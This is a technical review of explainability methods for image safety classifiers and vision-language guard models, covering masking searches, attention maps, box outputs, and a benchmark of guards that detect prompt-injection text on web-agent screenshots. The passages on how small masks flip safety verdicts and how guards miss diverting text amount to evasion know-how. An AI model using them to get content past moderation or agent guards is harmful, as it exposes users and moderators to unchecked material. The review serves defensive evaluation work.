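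CSE was tested on 585 sexual, bullying and self-harm images. Averaged over the three categories, it flipped 81.8 percent of verdicts and masked 40.1 percent of the image. It flipped 91 percent of verdicts on sexual images but 73 percent on self-harm images, where it masked half the image, a large share for a method meant to hide as little as possible. In 2023, CSRA masked 11 percent of the image in the self-harm category, though with different classifiers and segments.

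The choice of attribution map had little effect. Replacing FullGrad with Grad-CAM or any of three relatives lowered the flip rate on bullying images from 82.0 to 79.5 percent and left the other two rates unchanged. In the 2023 experiment, by contrast, masking the top 20 percent of pixels changed 69 percent of self-harm verdicts with FullGrad but only 25 percent with Grad-CAM++. Averaging a map over large segments and removing them until the verdict flips probably eliminates most such differences.

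Bethany and colleagues kept FullGrad and tried five segmentation methods, and the choice of method made a large difference. They adopted BASS, which adapts the number and shape of its segments to the image. SLIC is the method CSRA used, and SAM is a large model trained to outline objects. Each cell again gives the flip rate and the share of the image masked.

| Segmentation | Sexual | Bullying | Self-harm |
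|---|---|---|---|
| BASS | 91%, 35% | 82%, 35% | 73%, 50% |
| SLIC | 77%, 33% | 60%, 26% | 33%, 26% |
| Watershed | 51%, 32% | 50%, 24% | 33%, 25% |
| SAM | 30%, 33% | 50%, 40% | 40%, 71% |
| Felzenszwalb | 20%, 12% | 21%, 18% | 38%, 48% |

Area explains only part of this. Ten small segments hide less than ten large ones, and BASS hid more of the area of the self-harm images than SLIC did. But SAM hid even more and flipped far fewer verdicts.

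Segmentation also seems to account for CSE's advantage over CSRA. Bethany and colleagues report that CSE's flip rate was higher by 13.9 points on sexual images, 22.0 on bullying images and 39.5 on self-harm images. Switching CSE from SLIC to BASS raised its flip rate by 14.0, 22.0 and 39.4 points, so the new search added almost nothing. One would expect this if the classifier is roughly monotonic, because if hiding any combination of the top ten segments clears the image, hiding all ten does too, and greedy search eventually hides all ten. Trying every combination would mainly reduce the area hidden, which flip rates don't measure.

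### Is it the unsafe region?

The introduction to the 2024 paper says the method segments "only the unsafe regions with an accuracy of 81.8%". That figure is the flip rate, which doesn't compare the masked regions with human outlines of the unsafe content. A flip shows that the classifier's decision depended on the masked area, although, as discussed earlier, the black filler may itself affect the score. If a self-harm classifier had learned to rely on bathroom tiles, CSE could mask the tiles and leave the wound visible, and the image would still count as a success.

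The 2023 paper comes closer with a check by eye. Bethany and colleagues ran their full system on 1,020 sexual and self-harm images from 4chan, Twitter and the gore site BestGore, and counted a success only if all the authors judged the masked image safe. The system succeeded on 445 of 510 sexual images and 488 of 510 self-harm images. This is decent evidence that the masks usually covered the harmful content, but it doesn't show how much harmless content they also covered, since a mask over the entire image would have passed.

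A successor, *Malicious Image Analysis via Vision-Language Segmentation Fusion* (Hang, He and colleagues, 2025), uses SAM to outline objects, then merges overlapping outlines and keeps a short list of regions. Each region is blacked out in turn, and the VLM Qwen-VL is then prompted to judge whether the picture still contains harmful content under a written policy. The test is repeated with everything except the region blacked out. The model's values for "yes" and "no" give a score for each version, and the scores are combined into a heatmap. Testing both versions helps when the evidence is redundant, because in a picture of two pistols, either pistol alone would still get a "yes". The paper also compares its regions with outlines drawn by people.

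Annotators outlined every object that made each of 790 images harmful, such as a syringe, a gun or a wound. On a sample of 100 images, the heatmap covered at least half the area of 85.8 percent of these objects (its recall), and 78.1 percent of the regions it highlighted were harmful. Recall was lowest for illegal activities (80 percent) and violence (82 percent), where the evidence may be a casino scene or a bloodstain with no clear outline.

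So probing a model with masks can find what people consider harmful, at least in images chosen because they contain it. But Hang and colleagues don't measure how often hiding the highlighted regions together would change the model's answer. CSE reports such flip rates but has no human outlines to compare its regions with. Reporting both for the same images would show how often the region that changes the model's answer differs from the one people outline. It would also help explain the 22 percent of highlighted regions that weren't harmful, which could be errors in the map or features the model uses as shortcuts.

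*Disciplined Diffusion* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) localizes unsafe content in generated images by testing one patch at a time. It adds noise to the patch in the generator's compressed version of the image and measures how much this lowers the image's similarity to a set of unsafe concepts. An automatic cut-off separates sensitive patches from the rest, and the system blurs the sensitive ones. The method does not search for a region whose removal flips a classifier's decision, and the decision to intervene comes from the text prompt, so the blurred patches explain the similarity score and not the flag. Testing patches individually can also miss redundant content, such as two nude figures. Because the cut-off splits any uneven set of patch scores in two, a false alarm over a harmless image would still blur part of it.

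None of these methods helps with a violation that the classifier missed, since there is no flag to remove. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) addresses the equivalent problem for scans that a classifier calls healthy. Their method takes pixel values that were sufficient for a "tumor" verdict on a similar scan and shifts a small patch of the healthy-looking scan toward them until the verdict changes. The patch needn't resemble a tumor. If a meaningless smudge is enough to change the verdict, the classifier has a weakness that a developer could also look for in a safety classifier.

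### Blurring and retraining

CSRA and CSE were both built for blurring. An investigator may need to see a face, a tattoo or a landmark in an image but prefer not to see its worst part, and a small mask keeps such evidence visible. Bethany and colleagues showed 100 social media users two sensitive images, fully blurred for half of the users and partly blurred for the other half. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the partly blurred images 4.7 for providing enough information and the fully blurred ones 2.3. These ratings came from ordinary users and don't show how blurring affects moderators.

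A search for the smallest region stops as soon as the score drops below the threshold, so blurring only that region may leave part of a naked body visible. To protect viewers, someone could set a much lower target score or add a margin around the mask, and accept losing some harmless detail.

A safety classifier's map can also help to repair the model that made an image. Xing, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Focus-N-Fix*, retrain an image generator so that it changes the offending part of its pictures and leaves the rest alone. Unlike an image editor, the retrained generator needs no map or mask when someone uses it. During training, the original generator produces a picture I₀ and the new one produces a picture I from the same prompt and the same random noise. A gradient map from a safety classifier, cut off at a threshold and slightly enlarged, gives a mask M that is 1 in the problem region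 and 0 elsewhere. Training then maximizes

r(I) − β · ‖(1 − M) ⊙ (I₀ − I)‖,

where r(I) is higher when the classifier finds the picture less explicit, and β sets the penalty for changes outside the mask.

Xing and colleagues tested Focus-N-Fix on 100 prompts that had led Stable Diffusion v1.4 to make overly sexual pictures, with 11 people rating each result. The new pictures were safer for 69 percent of prompts and less safe for 1 percent. Retraining without the regional penalty made 59 percent safer and 11 percent less safe. It also introduced more visual flaws or strayed further from the prompt in 52 percent of cases, compared with 26 percent for Focus-N-Fix.

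Because people judged the pictures, this is better evidence of a real improvement than a changed verdict from the classifier that guided the training. It is weaker evidence that the map located the problem correctly, because the penalty discourages changes outside the mask but doesn't forbid them, and training could still fix a problem the map had missed. Repeating the experiment with random masks of the same size would show how much the mask's location contributed to the improvement.

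## Attention maps in transformer-based safety models

Most newer safety classifiers contain a transformer, which already computes something that resembles a heatmap. In every layer, each token takes information from other tokens according to numerical weights, known as attention. An attention map shows these weights over the patches of the image. It requires no masked copies and no gradients, because the model computes the weights whenever it scores an image. But a weight only measures how much one token takes from another, and the score may depend on something else.

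### Queries, keys and values

CLIP ViT-L/14, the encoder behind LAION's detector of sexual images, cuts a picture 224 pixels square into 256 patches and turns each patch into a token. An attention layer computes three lists of numbers from every token: a query, a key and a value. If one token's query closely matches another token's key, the first token draws heavily on the second, and what it receives is the second token's value. The weight with which token t draws on token i is

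α_ti = exp(q_t · k_i / √d) / Σ_j exp(q_t · k_j / √d),

where q and k are the query and key, and d is their length. The weights are positive and add up to 1. Token t then receives

o_t = Σ_i α_ti · v_i,

where v_i is the value of token i, and the layer adds a transformed version of this sum to what token t already contained.

Each layer computes attention several times in parallel, in units called heads that each have their own queries, keys and values. CLIP ViT-L/14 has 24 layers of 16 heads, so one photograph produces 384 sets of attention weights for the class token alone.

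A guard model adds a language model, which is a second transformer. Its input is usually one sequence of image tokens and text tokens, and the text includes the policy. Each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The "yes" or "no" comes from the last token, so the usual attention map for a guard shows how heavily that token draws on each image token.

### Four ways to draw the map

The simplest map uses a single layer. *Anatomy of a Feeling* (2025) describes one for Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, which receives the image through separate cross-attention layers. The researchers resized each photograph to 560 by 560 pixels, which gives a 40 by 40 grid of 14-pixel patches, or 1,600 image tokens. They averaged the attention weights on each image token and placed each average at its token's position on the grid.

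Averaging over heads is the second choice to make. With H heads, the map for layer ℓ is

a^(ℓ) = (1/H) · Σ_h a^(ℓ,h).

Averaging attention across heads is convenient, but if one head out of 32 puts all its weight on a weapon and the others put none there, the weapon gets only about 3 percent of the averaged attention.

A one-layer map also assumes that a token still represents its own patch, although earlier layers have already mixed the tokens. Attention rollout tries to trace the weights back to the original patches by multiplying the layers' weight matrices:

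Ã_ℓ = A_ℓ · Ã_(ℓ−1).

Suppose that in layer 2 the class token gives the knife token a weight of 0.9 and the stain token 0.1. In layer 1, however, the knife token took 0.8 of its content from the stain and only 0.2 from itself, while the stain token drew only on itself. Rollout gives the knife 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and the stain 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.82, the reverse of the layer 2 map. (Many versions also add an identity matrix in each layer, because tokens carry their old contents forward.)

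*Protego* (2025) points out that plain rollout gives the same map whichever category the user wants to explain. This is a serious problem for safety classifiers that put a small scoring model on a frozen CLIP encoder, because the encoder computes all its attention before the scoring model runs. A nudity classifier and a weapon classifier on the same encoder would have identical attention maps for the same image, as would a scoring model with random weights, so the map can't explain why a particular classifier flagged the image. In a guard model, the policy text can affect the last token's attention, but the map is still the same for "yes" and "no".

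Gradient-weighted attention makes the map specific to an output. *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2026) describes a version for VLMs, based on earlier work. It computes the gradient G of an output measure with respect to every attention weight, sets negative gradients to zero, uses the result to weight the attention, and carries the products across layers. A typical form for one layer is

Ā = I + average over heads of [max(0, G) ⊙ A],

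where I is the identity matrix. For a guard, the output to differentiate is again z_yes − z_no, and cutting the negative gradients hides evidence against the flag, as it does in Grad-CAM.

### Why a large weight can have little effect

The first reason is that the weights leave out the values. Consider a toy classifier with one attention head, whose logit is w times the class token's output. The kitchen photograph might give it these illustrative numbers:

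| Patch | Attention weight | Effect of its value, w · v | Contribution to the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank wall | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Knife | 0.20 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| Stain | 0.10 | 12.00 | 1.20 |

The stain contributes 79 percent of the logit but receives a tenth of the attention, while the brightest patch in the attention map contributes almost nothing. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026), a study of safety in VLMs, measures the effects of attention weights and values separately. It keeps the original attention weights, changes the values that come from the image, and recomputes the last token's output. Any change in the output must then come from the values, and an attention map wouldn't show it.

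Image information can also reach the last token indirectly. The same study measures how this information passes into the text tokens, where the last token can pick it up. A map of the last token's attention to the image misses this route, and the last token can give the image little direct attention. In *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens* (2025), image tokens received on average 10.9 percent of the last answer token's attention in LLaVA-1.5 and 2.3 percent in Qwen2.5-VL. Software that rescales each map to its own maximum hides how small these shares are.

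Attention sinks are tokens that collect a lot of attention without carrying content that the answer needs. A common explanation is that a head's weights must add up to 1, so a head with no relevant token to attend to still has to put its weight somewhere. On an image, a sink can appear as a bright patch over empty sky or wall, and a moderator could easily mistake this patch for a shortcut feature. *AnswerMap* asked a VLM about objects in different places and found that the center of the attention map barely moved, because most of the weight stayed on sinks.

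### The case for attention maps

There are reasonable arguments for using attention maps. The attention weights are part of the computation that produced the classifier's answer, rather than a simplified model fitted afterwards. The image also stays intact, which avoids the risk that a gray square covering part of it will change the score by its own shape. The maps take little extra computation, and in some models they clearly highlight the relevant part of the image.

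The best evidence for that last point comes from question answering. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used images on which people had marked the evidence needed for an answer. In LLaVA-1.5, the first layer spread its attention almost evenly over the image, layers 6 to 11 put little weight on the image, and layers 16 to 26 concentrated on small regions that matched the evidence. Attention also concentrated in the late layers of several model families, even when the answer was wrong.

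Liu and colleagues used about 100 annotated examples to find the 10 percent of layers that best matched the human marks. With those layers, a patch inside the marked evidence outranked a patch outside it 79 to 85 percent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 57 to 76 percent when they averaged all layers. Chance is 50 percent. Doing the same for a guard model would require flagged images with marked evidence, and the result would have the usual limits of an overlap test.

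They then darkened the parts of each image that received little attention and asked the questions again. Exact-match accuracy rose by an average of 5.7 points across eight models, which suggests that the highlighted regions contained information the models had underused. The result is weaker evidence about each model's own attention, because the maps for the LLaVA and InternVL models, half of the eight, came from Qwen2.5-VL due to a memory problem. One of these models had the largest gain, 11.1 points, while the four models that used attention from their own family gained 4.6 to 6.5 points. All four tasks involved reading text in documents, graphics or photographs, where the evidence is small and easy to mark.

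Masking experiments are more direct, and some support attention maps. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) hid the regions that its model attended to most, and accuracy fell by 47.3 points, from 83.8 to 36.5 percent. Hiding the same number of random regions lowered accuracy by 6.1 points. This is strong evidence, but the model had a component trained to find relevant regions, which an ordinary guard model lacks.

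The results for ordinary classifiers are mixed. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) tested a small vision transformer that detects manufacturing defects. Rollout scored 0.221 for deletion, where lower is better, while Grad-CAM scored 0.492, no better than a random map at 0.480. In a follow-up, the last layer's attention scored 0.367, so tracing the weights through all the layers helped. On a second dataset the order reversed, and RISE beat both attention methods. A vendor therefore can't assume that an attention map that works on one set of images will work on another.

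Raw attention may also contain more information than a plain average shows. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* tested how well attention predicts the effect of blocking a model's access to parts of an image. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the prediction score was 0.31 for random values, 0.40 for averaged attention, and 0.72 for a method that learned a separate weight for every head in every layer. The learned method matched the best gradient method (0.71) in about a hundredth of the running time. Training took about 4.5 hours on one GPU and used 2,000 examples, each with 32 random combinations of blocked regions. A guard's developer could train the estimator once and then quickly draw a map for every flag, but would need to test it on the guard's own verdicts.

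### Attention and correct answers

Many people read a sharp, compact attention map as a sign that the answer is trustworthy. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan et al., 2026) tested this assumption on LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL, which have 3 to 7 billion parameters. The 3,090 test items included 1,000 yes/no questions about objects, 90 open-ended questions, and 2,000 questions on counting and spatial relations.

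They kept the patches that held the top 30 percent of the attention and counted the separate clusters. The number of clusters beyond the first had a correlation of 0.001 with whether the answer was correct. Entropy, which is high when attention is spread out, had a correlation of −0.012. Both correlations are indistinguishable from zero.

In about 15 percent of the LLaVA failures that Mann and colleagues examined, the attention was compact and on the right object, for example on a chair when the model answered that there was no chair. In about 22 percent of the correct cases, attention was scattered, mostly for questions such as whether it was a rainy day, where scattered attention seems sensible.

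Hiding the 30 percent of patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 points for LLaVA and 11.3 for PaliGemma. Mann and colleagues conclude that attention is necessary for extracting features but is a poor indicator of whether the model will interpret them correctly. The masking result is hard to interpret because they report no control that hides random patches.

*Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports the same findings. The two papers share most of their authors, the three models, the 3,090 items, both correlations and both masking results, so they count as one set of experiments rather than a replication.

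Attention maps could be faithful despite the near-zero correlation between their sharpness and the classifier's correctness. Suppose a violence classifier responds to red smears and flags 100 images, of which 50 show injuries and 50 show tomato sauce. A faithful map highlights the red patches equally sharply in all 100, so its sharpness has no correlation with whether the flag is right, even though the map shows exactly what the classifier used. Sharpness can also predict correctness when the map highlights places the classifier didn't use, for example if attention spreads out on blurry photographs and the classifier makes more mistakes on them.

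The cluster count and the entropy also ignore location, so a compact cluster on the knife gets the same values as an equally compact one on the wall. The experiment is therefore good evidence against telling moderators to trust a flag because its heatmap looks focused, but it provides little evidence about whether the highlighted patch affected the score.

The wrong answers that Liu and colleagues report are similarly ambiguous. A model may attend to the right evidence and misread it, in which case the map is faithful and the error came later. Or it may attend to the evidence but answer from habits learned from text, in which case the highlighted region had little to do with the answer. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) also found correct attention alongside wrong descriptions and favors the second explanation, though it reports other cases in which attention missed the relevant region altogether.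 One way to distinguish the two explanations is to mask the highlighted region when the answer is wrong. If masking that region changes the answer and masking random regions doesn't, the answer depended on the content of the highlighted region.

A model's internal states can be a better guide than attention to which of its answers to doubt. Mann and colleagues trained a small model to predict from LLaVA's internal states whether its answers to the yes/no questions were correct. The small model ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 96 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for a model trained on attention from all 32 layers. A platform could use a similar model to send doubtful flags to a human reviewer, but it wouldn't show the reviewer which part of the image to check.

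### AnswerMap and the model's own answers

*AnswerMap* avoids attention altogether and uses the probabilities of the model's answers. In full, the method works like this:

1. Cut the image into K horizontal strips and K vertical strips.
2. Show the model each strip alone and ask whether the thing in question is present.
3. Compute the probability p of "yes" with the formula that Shieldstral uses for its score.
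4. Give the cell in row i and column j the value M_ij = p_i(row) × p_j(column).

With K = 8, this method produces a 64-cell grid in 16 calls, while occlusion on the same grid takes 65 calls. The user needs only the probabilities of the first word of the answer. The researchers also ran the method on the closed model GPT-6-sol through its public interface.

They first asked the model to point to the object and checked whether the point fell on a high-valued part of the map. The second test was the masking test described earlier, with the top eight cells hidden. The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-4B. The agreement column shows how often the cell containing the model's point outranked a random cell, so 0.5 is chance.

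| Method | Agreement | Answers changed, text in photographs | Answers changed, general questions | Seconds per map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap | 0.824 | 53.4% | 22.4% | 0.41 |
| Occlusion | 0.649 | 48.8% | 18.2% | 1.80 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 0.656 | 36.8% | 17.1% | 0.18 |
| Attention, best layer | 0.380 | 18.8% | 3.0% | 0.07 |
| Attention rollout | 0.457 | 9.5% | 3.4% | 0.59 |
| Random | 0.486 | 8.2% | 4.5% | not reported |

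The researchers conclude that attention fails both tests. This slightly underrates the best layer, because the regions it highlighted changed more than twice as many answers as random regions did when the task was to read text. On general questions, they did no better than random. This fits with Liu and colleagues' favorable results, which also came from reading tasks. Gradient weighting helped a lot on both kinds of question.

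AnswerMap's lead over occlusion is less impressive in the masking test than in the pointing test. On three other models, the two methods were within a percentage point of each other on text in photographs. AnswerMap is about four times as fast, which may be the better reason to use it. The pointing test is also limited, because both the map and the model's point come from prompting the model to locate something. Neither shows that an earlier answer depended on that location.

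One experiment used yes/no questions about whether an object was present, a task fairly close to a safety verdict. The model answered "yes" 4,006 times, and the object was absent in 223 of those cases. The highest value in the map was greater for a correct "yes" than for an incorrect one 83 percent of the time. If this carried over to guards, a "weapon" flag with no strong peak in the map would be worth rechecking. However, a false flag caused by a tomato stain might still produce a strong peak, because the guard could give the same wrong answer when given only the strip containing the stain.

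The method can also highlight empty areas when an image contains more than one weapon. Suppose an image has one pistol in the top left corner and another in the bottom right, and is divided into two rows and two columns. Every row and column contains a pistol, so each might get a "yes" probability of 0.9. Multiplying these gives all four cells 0.81, including the two empty ones. Combining grids of different sizes sharpens the map but doesn't remove these false peaks.

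A strip also lacks its surroundings, like the crops in Compton's nudity experiment, so the model might output "no" for every strip when a violation depends on two distant objects.

### Evidence from safety judgments

None of the experiments above tested a guard model. Most involved general question answering, and the industrial study used a defect classifier. The closest safety work also uses general VLMs.

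In *Attention Misses Visual Risk*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2025) used attention maps to investigate why VLMs help with dangerous requests. They asked LLaVA-1.5-7B "How can I make the item in the image?" with pictures of either firearms and explosives or harmless objects such as chairs. The model put little attention on the object in either case, and its internal states for safe and unsafe requests were hard to tell apart. Adding a short description of the image increased both the attention on the object and the separation between the two groups of states. But the description also identified the object, so the experiment doesn't show that the extra attention caused the greater separation. Removing the image but keeping the description reduced the separation, so the image still contributed something.

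*Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) measures a similar contrast. In the layers most involved in refusing requests, harmful words received 16.2 percent of the attention on text, while harmful image tokens received 3.0 percent of the attention on the image. These figures aren't directly comparable. An object that covers 3 percent of an image would get 3 percent of the attention if the model spread it evenly, whereas a single harmful word can make up a large share of a short request.

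Results from medical VLMs are a reason for caution about heatmaps from general models. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) compared the medical VLMs' heatmaps with control boxes and with radiologists' outlines, then covered patches to see whether the highlighted ones affected the output. Every VLM failed at least one of the three tests, while classifiers trained on chest X-rays passed all of them. Guard models have specialized training, like the X-ray classifiers, but the architecture of a VLM, so it is hard to guess which group they would resemble.

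The most informative study of safety verdicts replaces parts of the model's internal state instead of reading its attention. Dehghan Tarzjani, Wijewardena and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts*, built 60 pairs of images in which a small change makes the answer to a question unsafe, such as a different traffic light for "Can I cross the light now?". They prompted three general VLMs to classify each combination of image and question as safe or unsafe. They then ran the unsafe version, but at one layer replaced the states of the tokens in the edited region with those from the safe version. The measure is

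recovery = (P_patched − P_unsafe) / (P_safe − P_unsafe),

where each P is the probability that the model gives to "safe". If the probability is 0.10 for the unsafe image, 0.90 for the safe one and 0.70 after the replacement, recovery is 0.75.

Replacing the edited region's states in the earlier layers changed the verdict. Replacing the last token's state did so only in later layers, presumably because the information had moved to that token by then. The analysis covers only pairs that the model judged correctly, and 46 of the 60 image pairs also differ somewhat outside the intended region. Still, the pattern appeared in all three models, and it raises a problem for attention maps drawn from late layers. If a guard model works the same way, the last token may still attend strongly to the knife in a layer where changing the knife's tokens would no longer change the verdict.

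## Boxes and written reasons given by the guard model itself

When prompted to locate a violation, a guard model can also write box coordinates or a sentence about what breaks the policy, and a moderator can use either without a heatmap. Whether this output explains the flag depends on how the system produces it. Some systems compute the verdict from the box, so the box helps cause the flag. In others, the model writes a box or a reason alongside its verdict, and nothing guarantees that the two are connected.

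### Verdicts computed from boxes

A part detector is a network that looks for particular objects or body parts and outputs a box for each one it finds. The NudeNet package includes one, and its developer, notai-tech, lists 18 classes, from exposed genitals to faces and covered feet. Most of these are harmless, so a separate rule has to turn the detections into a flag. *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (2024), which uses NudeNet to check generated images for nudity, applies a rule of this form:

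flag the image if score_j > t for any box j whose class is on the list.

In several of its tests, t is 0.45 and the list has six exposed body parts, including male breasts. Another test uses an older version of NudeNet and a list of four parts that excludes male breasts. A photograph of a shirtless man could therefore break the first rule but not the second.

This design makes the reversal question easy to answer. Suppose the detector finds two listed body parts, with scores of 0.80 and 0.60. If t is 0.45, someone appealing the flag has to cover both, but if t is 0.70, they only have to cover the first. Redundant evidence left the occlusion map of the two pistols almost blank, but it isn't a problem here because the detector lists every box separately.

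The box doesn't show why the detector assigned that class to that area, though. Its score for a bare shoulder might depend on bedsheets outside the box, and as with any other classifier, you would have to mask the bedsheets to find out. Detectors also miss anything outside their classes. Xu and colleagues tested a weapon detector that draws boxes, and its accuracy was 54 percent on images of weapons, 31 percent on images of gunmen, and zero on four sets of other unsafe images. SafeVision scored 97 percent on the weapon images and 74 percent on the gunman images.

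Bao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VMODA*, combine a detector with a VLM, which removes the fixed list of forbidden classes. Their system, VModA, inspects regions like this:

1. One network lists the objects, people and scenes in the image, and another draws a box around each.
2. For each box, the system outlines the region in red on the full picture and places an enlarged copy beside it.
3. It prompts a VLM to judge whether the enlarged part breaks the rule, and samples ten answers.
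4. A language model combines the ten answers into one judgment and ignores refusals.

VModA runs the zoom step after checking the whole picture. If neither check finds a violation, it has the VLM describe the objects, their actions and any symbolism, and judges those descriptions too. The system flags the image if any step finds a violation. When a region triggers the flag, the system has therefore judged that region itself, but a flag from another step comes without a box. Bao and colleagues skip the zoom step for hateful memes because the meaning depends on the picture and words together.

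Even a region that triggers the flag may not contain what the judgment depended on, because the VLM also receives the full picture. It could judge the enlarged knife to be violent because of the red stain next to it in the full picture.

With GPT-4o as its VLM, VModA classified 98.5 percent of images correctly on a pornography dataset, compared with 92.7 percent for GPT-4o alone. It also caught 95 percent of 300 video frames of school bullying, while the best of three commercial services caught 41 percent. But each extra check adds a chance of a false alarm. If each region independently had a 2 percent chance of a false alarm, an image with 15 regions would have a 26 percent chance of at least one. On protest photographs rated as completely non-violent, VModA flagged 8 to 30 percent, depending on the VLM, while the commercial services flagged at most 4 percent. Bao and colleagues attribute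 some of VModA's flags to aggressive text or racist symbols, which the violence ratings didn't cover.

### How a model writes a box

Most guard models write a box as text, one token at a time, rather than using an attached detector. *Qwen-VL* (2023) describes a typical format, which gives the horizontal and vertical positions of the top left corner and then the bottom right corner, all rescaled to run from 0 to 1,000. One pair of special markers separates the box from ordinary text, and a second pair encloses the phrase that the box refers to.

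Suppose the kitchen photograph is 2,000 pixels wide and 1,500 high, and a guard writes (200, 400), (400, 600) for the knife. Horizontal positions convert to pixels as

x_pixel = x / 1,000 × image width,

and vertical positions use the height instead. The box therefore runs from pixel 400 to 800 across and from 600 to 900 down, an area of 400 × 300 = 120,000 pixels. A person has drawn a box of the same size 100 pixels further right, from 500 to 900. The two boxes share 300 × 300 = 90,000 pixels and jointly cover 120,000 + 120,000 − 90,000 = 150,000, so

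IoU = 90,000 / 150,000 = 0.60.

Shifting a perfectly placed box sideways by a quarter of its width lowers its IoU from 1 to 0.6. IoU also falls when a box is too large. A box around the whole photograph contains the knife but scores only 120,000 / 3,000,000 = 0.04.

If software read the guard's numbers as pixels, the box would run from 200 to 400 across and from 400 to 600 down, and its IoU with the person's box would be zero. This mistake is easy to make because formats vary. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) says that Qwen3-VL uses the 0–1,000 scale but its predecessor did not. NudeNet's documentation gives an example box of [64, 182, 49, 51]. The last two numbers must be a width and a height, because a right edge at 49 would be to the left of the left edge at 64. Lee and Choi (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, compared six VLMs and found that reading every box as pixels pushed the IoU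 of almost every model below 0.01, which made the models look incapable of locating anything until each format was converted.

Current models are fairly good at boxing an object that someone describes to them. *BOP-Refer* (Hodan, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on phrases such as "the biggest mug", counting a box as correct if its IoU passed a threshold. The best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, reached an average precision (precision averaged over all levels of recall) of 72.6 percent, averaged over thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95.

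Vision-language models such as Qwen3-VL learn to find named objects. For Qwen3-VL's training data, an older model proposed objects, that model and a detector located them, and a filter removed doubtful boxes. A guard model has a harder task, because its policy describes a kind of violation rather than a particular object. Training on boxes for named objects also doesn't teach a model to report which region its own verdict depended on.

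### The right verdict with the wrong box

Lee and Choi's main experiment concerns guards for web agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on websites for a user. The guard receives the user's instruction and a screenshot, and has to decide whether any text on the page would divert the agent from the instruction. Diverting text is a different kind of violation from nudity or violence, but it is useful for testing explanations because the researchers know exactly where it is and can reverse the correct verdict by changing the instruction while keeping the image the same.

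The benchmark has 9,954 pairs of instructions and screenshots, and 62 percent of them contain diverting text. Each model wrote its reasoning, a verdict, a score from 0 to 100, a quotation of the offending text, and a box. Lee and Choi report five measures:

- **Average precision (AP)** shows how well the scores rank diverting cases above harmless ones. Random scores would get 0.620.
- **Grounding accuracy** is the share of correctly flagged cases in which the model's box has an IoU of at least 0.3 with the true box.
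- **Evidence-aligned detection (EAD)** is the share of all diverting cases that the model both flagged and located. It equals recall × grounding accuracy.
- **Instruction-side consistency** starts from the correctly flagged cases. The researchers replace the instruction with one that endorses the text the model quoted, and count how often the model withdraws its flag.
- **Image-side consistency** keeps the instruction and replaces the diverting text with harmless text in the same place and style. It is again the share of flags that the model withdraws.

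| Model | AP | Grounding accuracy | EAD | Instruction-side | Image-side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 0.886 | 0.886 | 0.640 | 0.999 | 0.798 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.769 | 0.940 | 0.453 | 0.587 | 0.695 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.752 | 0.788 | 0.426 | 0.552 | 0.608 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.751 | 0.117 | 0.047 | 0.299 | 0.655 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.726 | 0.028 | 0.018 | 0.529 | 0.229 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.709 | 0.476 | 0.201 | 0.898 | 0.463 |

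Qwen3-VL-8B and Llama-4-Scout have almost the same average precision, but Qwen flagged and located 42.6 percent of the diverting cases, while Llama flagged and located 4.7 percent. Most of the gap comes from box placement. Qwen flagged 54.1 percent of the cases and located 78.8 percent of those, while Llama flagged 40.3 percent and located 11.7 percent. Comparing the two on detection alone would not reveal that Llama's boxes usually land on unrelated parts of the page.

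Llama quoted the right text in 91 percent of the cases it correctly flagged, so when its box was wrong, it had usually identified the offending text but given bad coordinates. A wrong box is therefore weak evidence that the verdict depended on something else. This reasoning doesn't extend to Gemma-3-27B, which quoted the right text only 42.5 percent of the time.

Lee and Choi's method, ReadGate, uses this gap between reading and pointing to repair boxes. It draws the model's box on the screenshot and prompts the same model to transcribe the text inside, without showing it the earlier quotation. If the transcription matches the quotation closely enough, the box stays. Otherwise, ReadGate has the model choose among numbered strips of the page to find a new box. At a stricter IoU threshold of 0.5, ReadGate raised Llama's grounding accuracy from 0.038 to 0.327, but GPT-5.6-luna's only from 0.697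 to 0.717. An earlier version asked the model whether the quoted text was inside the box, and the model approved many useless boxes. A moderation tool that has a guard confirm its own box could easily have the same problem.

### Changing the evidence that the model cites

An accurate box doesn't show that the verdict depended on what was inside it either. Qwen3-VL-32B located the text in 94 percent of the cases it caught, the best result of the six models. But when the new instruction endorsed the text it had quoted, so that the text matched what the user wanted, it withdrew its flag in only 58.7 percent of cases. GPT-5.6-luna withdrew its flag in 99.9 percent of cases, so the test isn't unreasonably hard.

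A second intervention helps explain the failures. Lee and Choi had each model reduce the quotation to a single command, then judge whether following that command would deviate from the instruction. Llama-4-Scout's instruction-side consistency rose from 29.9 to 91.2 percent, which suggests that it could make the comparison but hadn't done so in its original verdict. Gemma-3-27B's consistency fell from 52.9 to 27.0 percent, probably because it was often comparing the wrong text.

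A weakness of the instruction-side test is that it relies on the model's own quotation and runs without the screenshot, so it doesn't repeat the original task under a new instruction. The image-side test does repeat the full task, and even GPT-5.6-luna kept about a fifth of its flags in that test after harmless text replaced the diverting text. Some of those flags are probably false alarms, since the model also flagged 11 percent of the benchmark's harmless pages.

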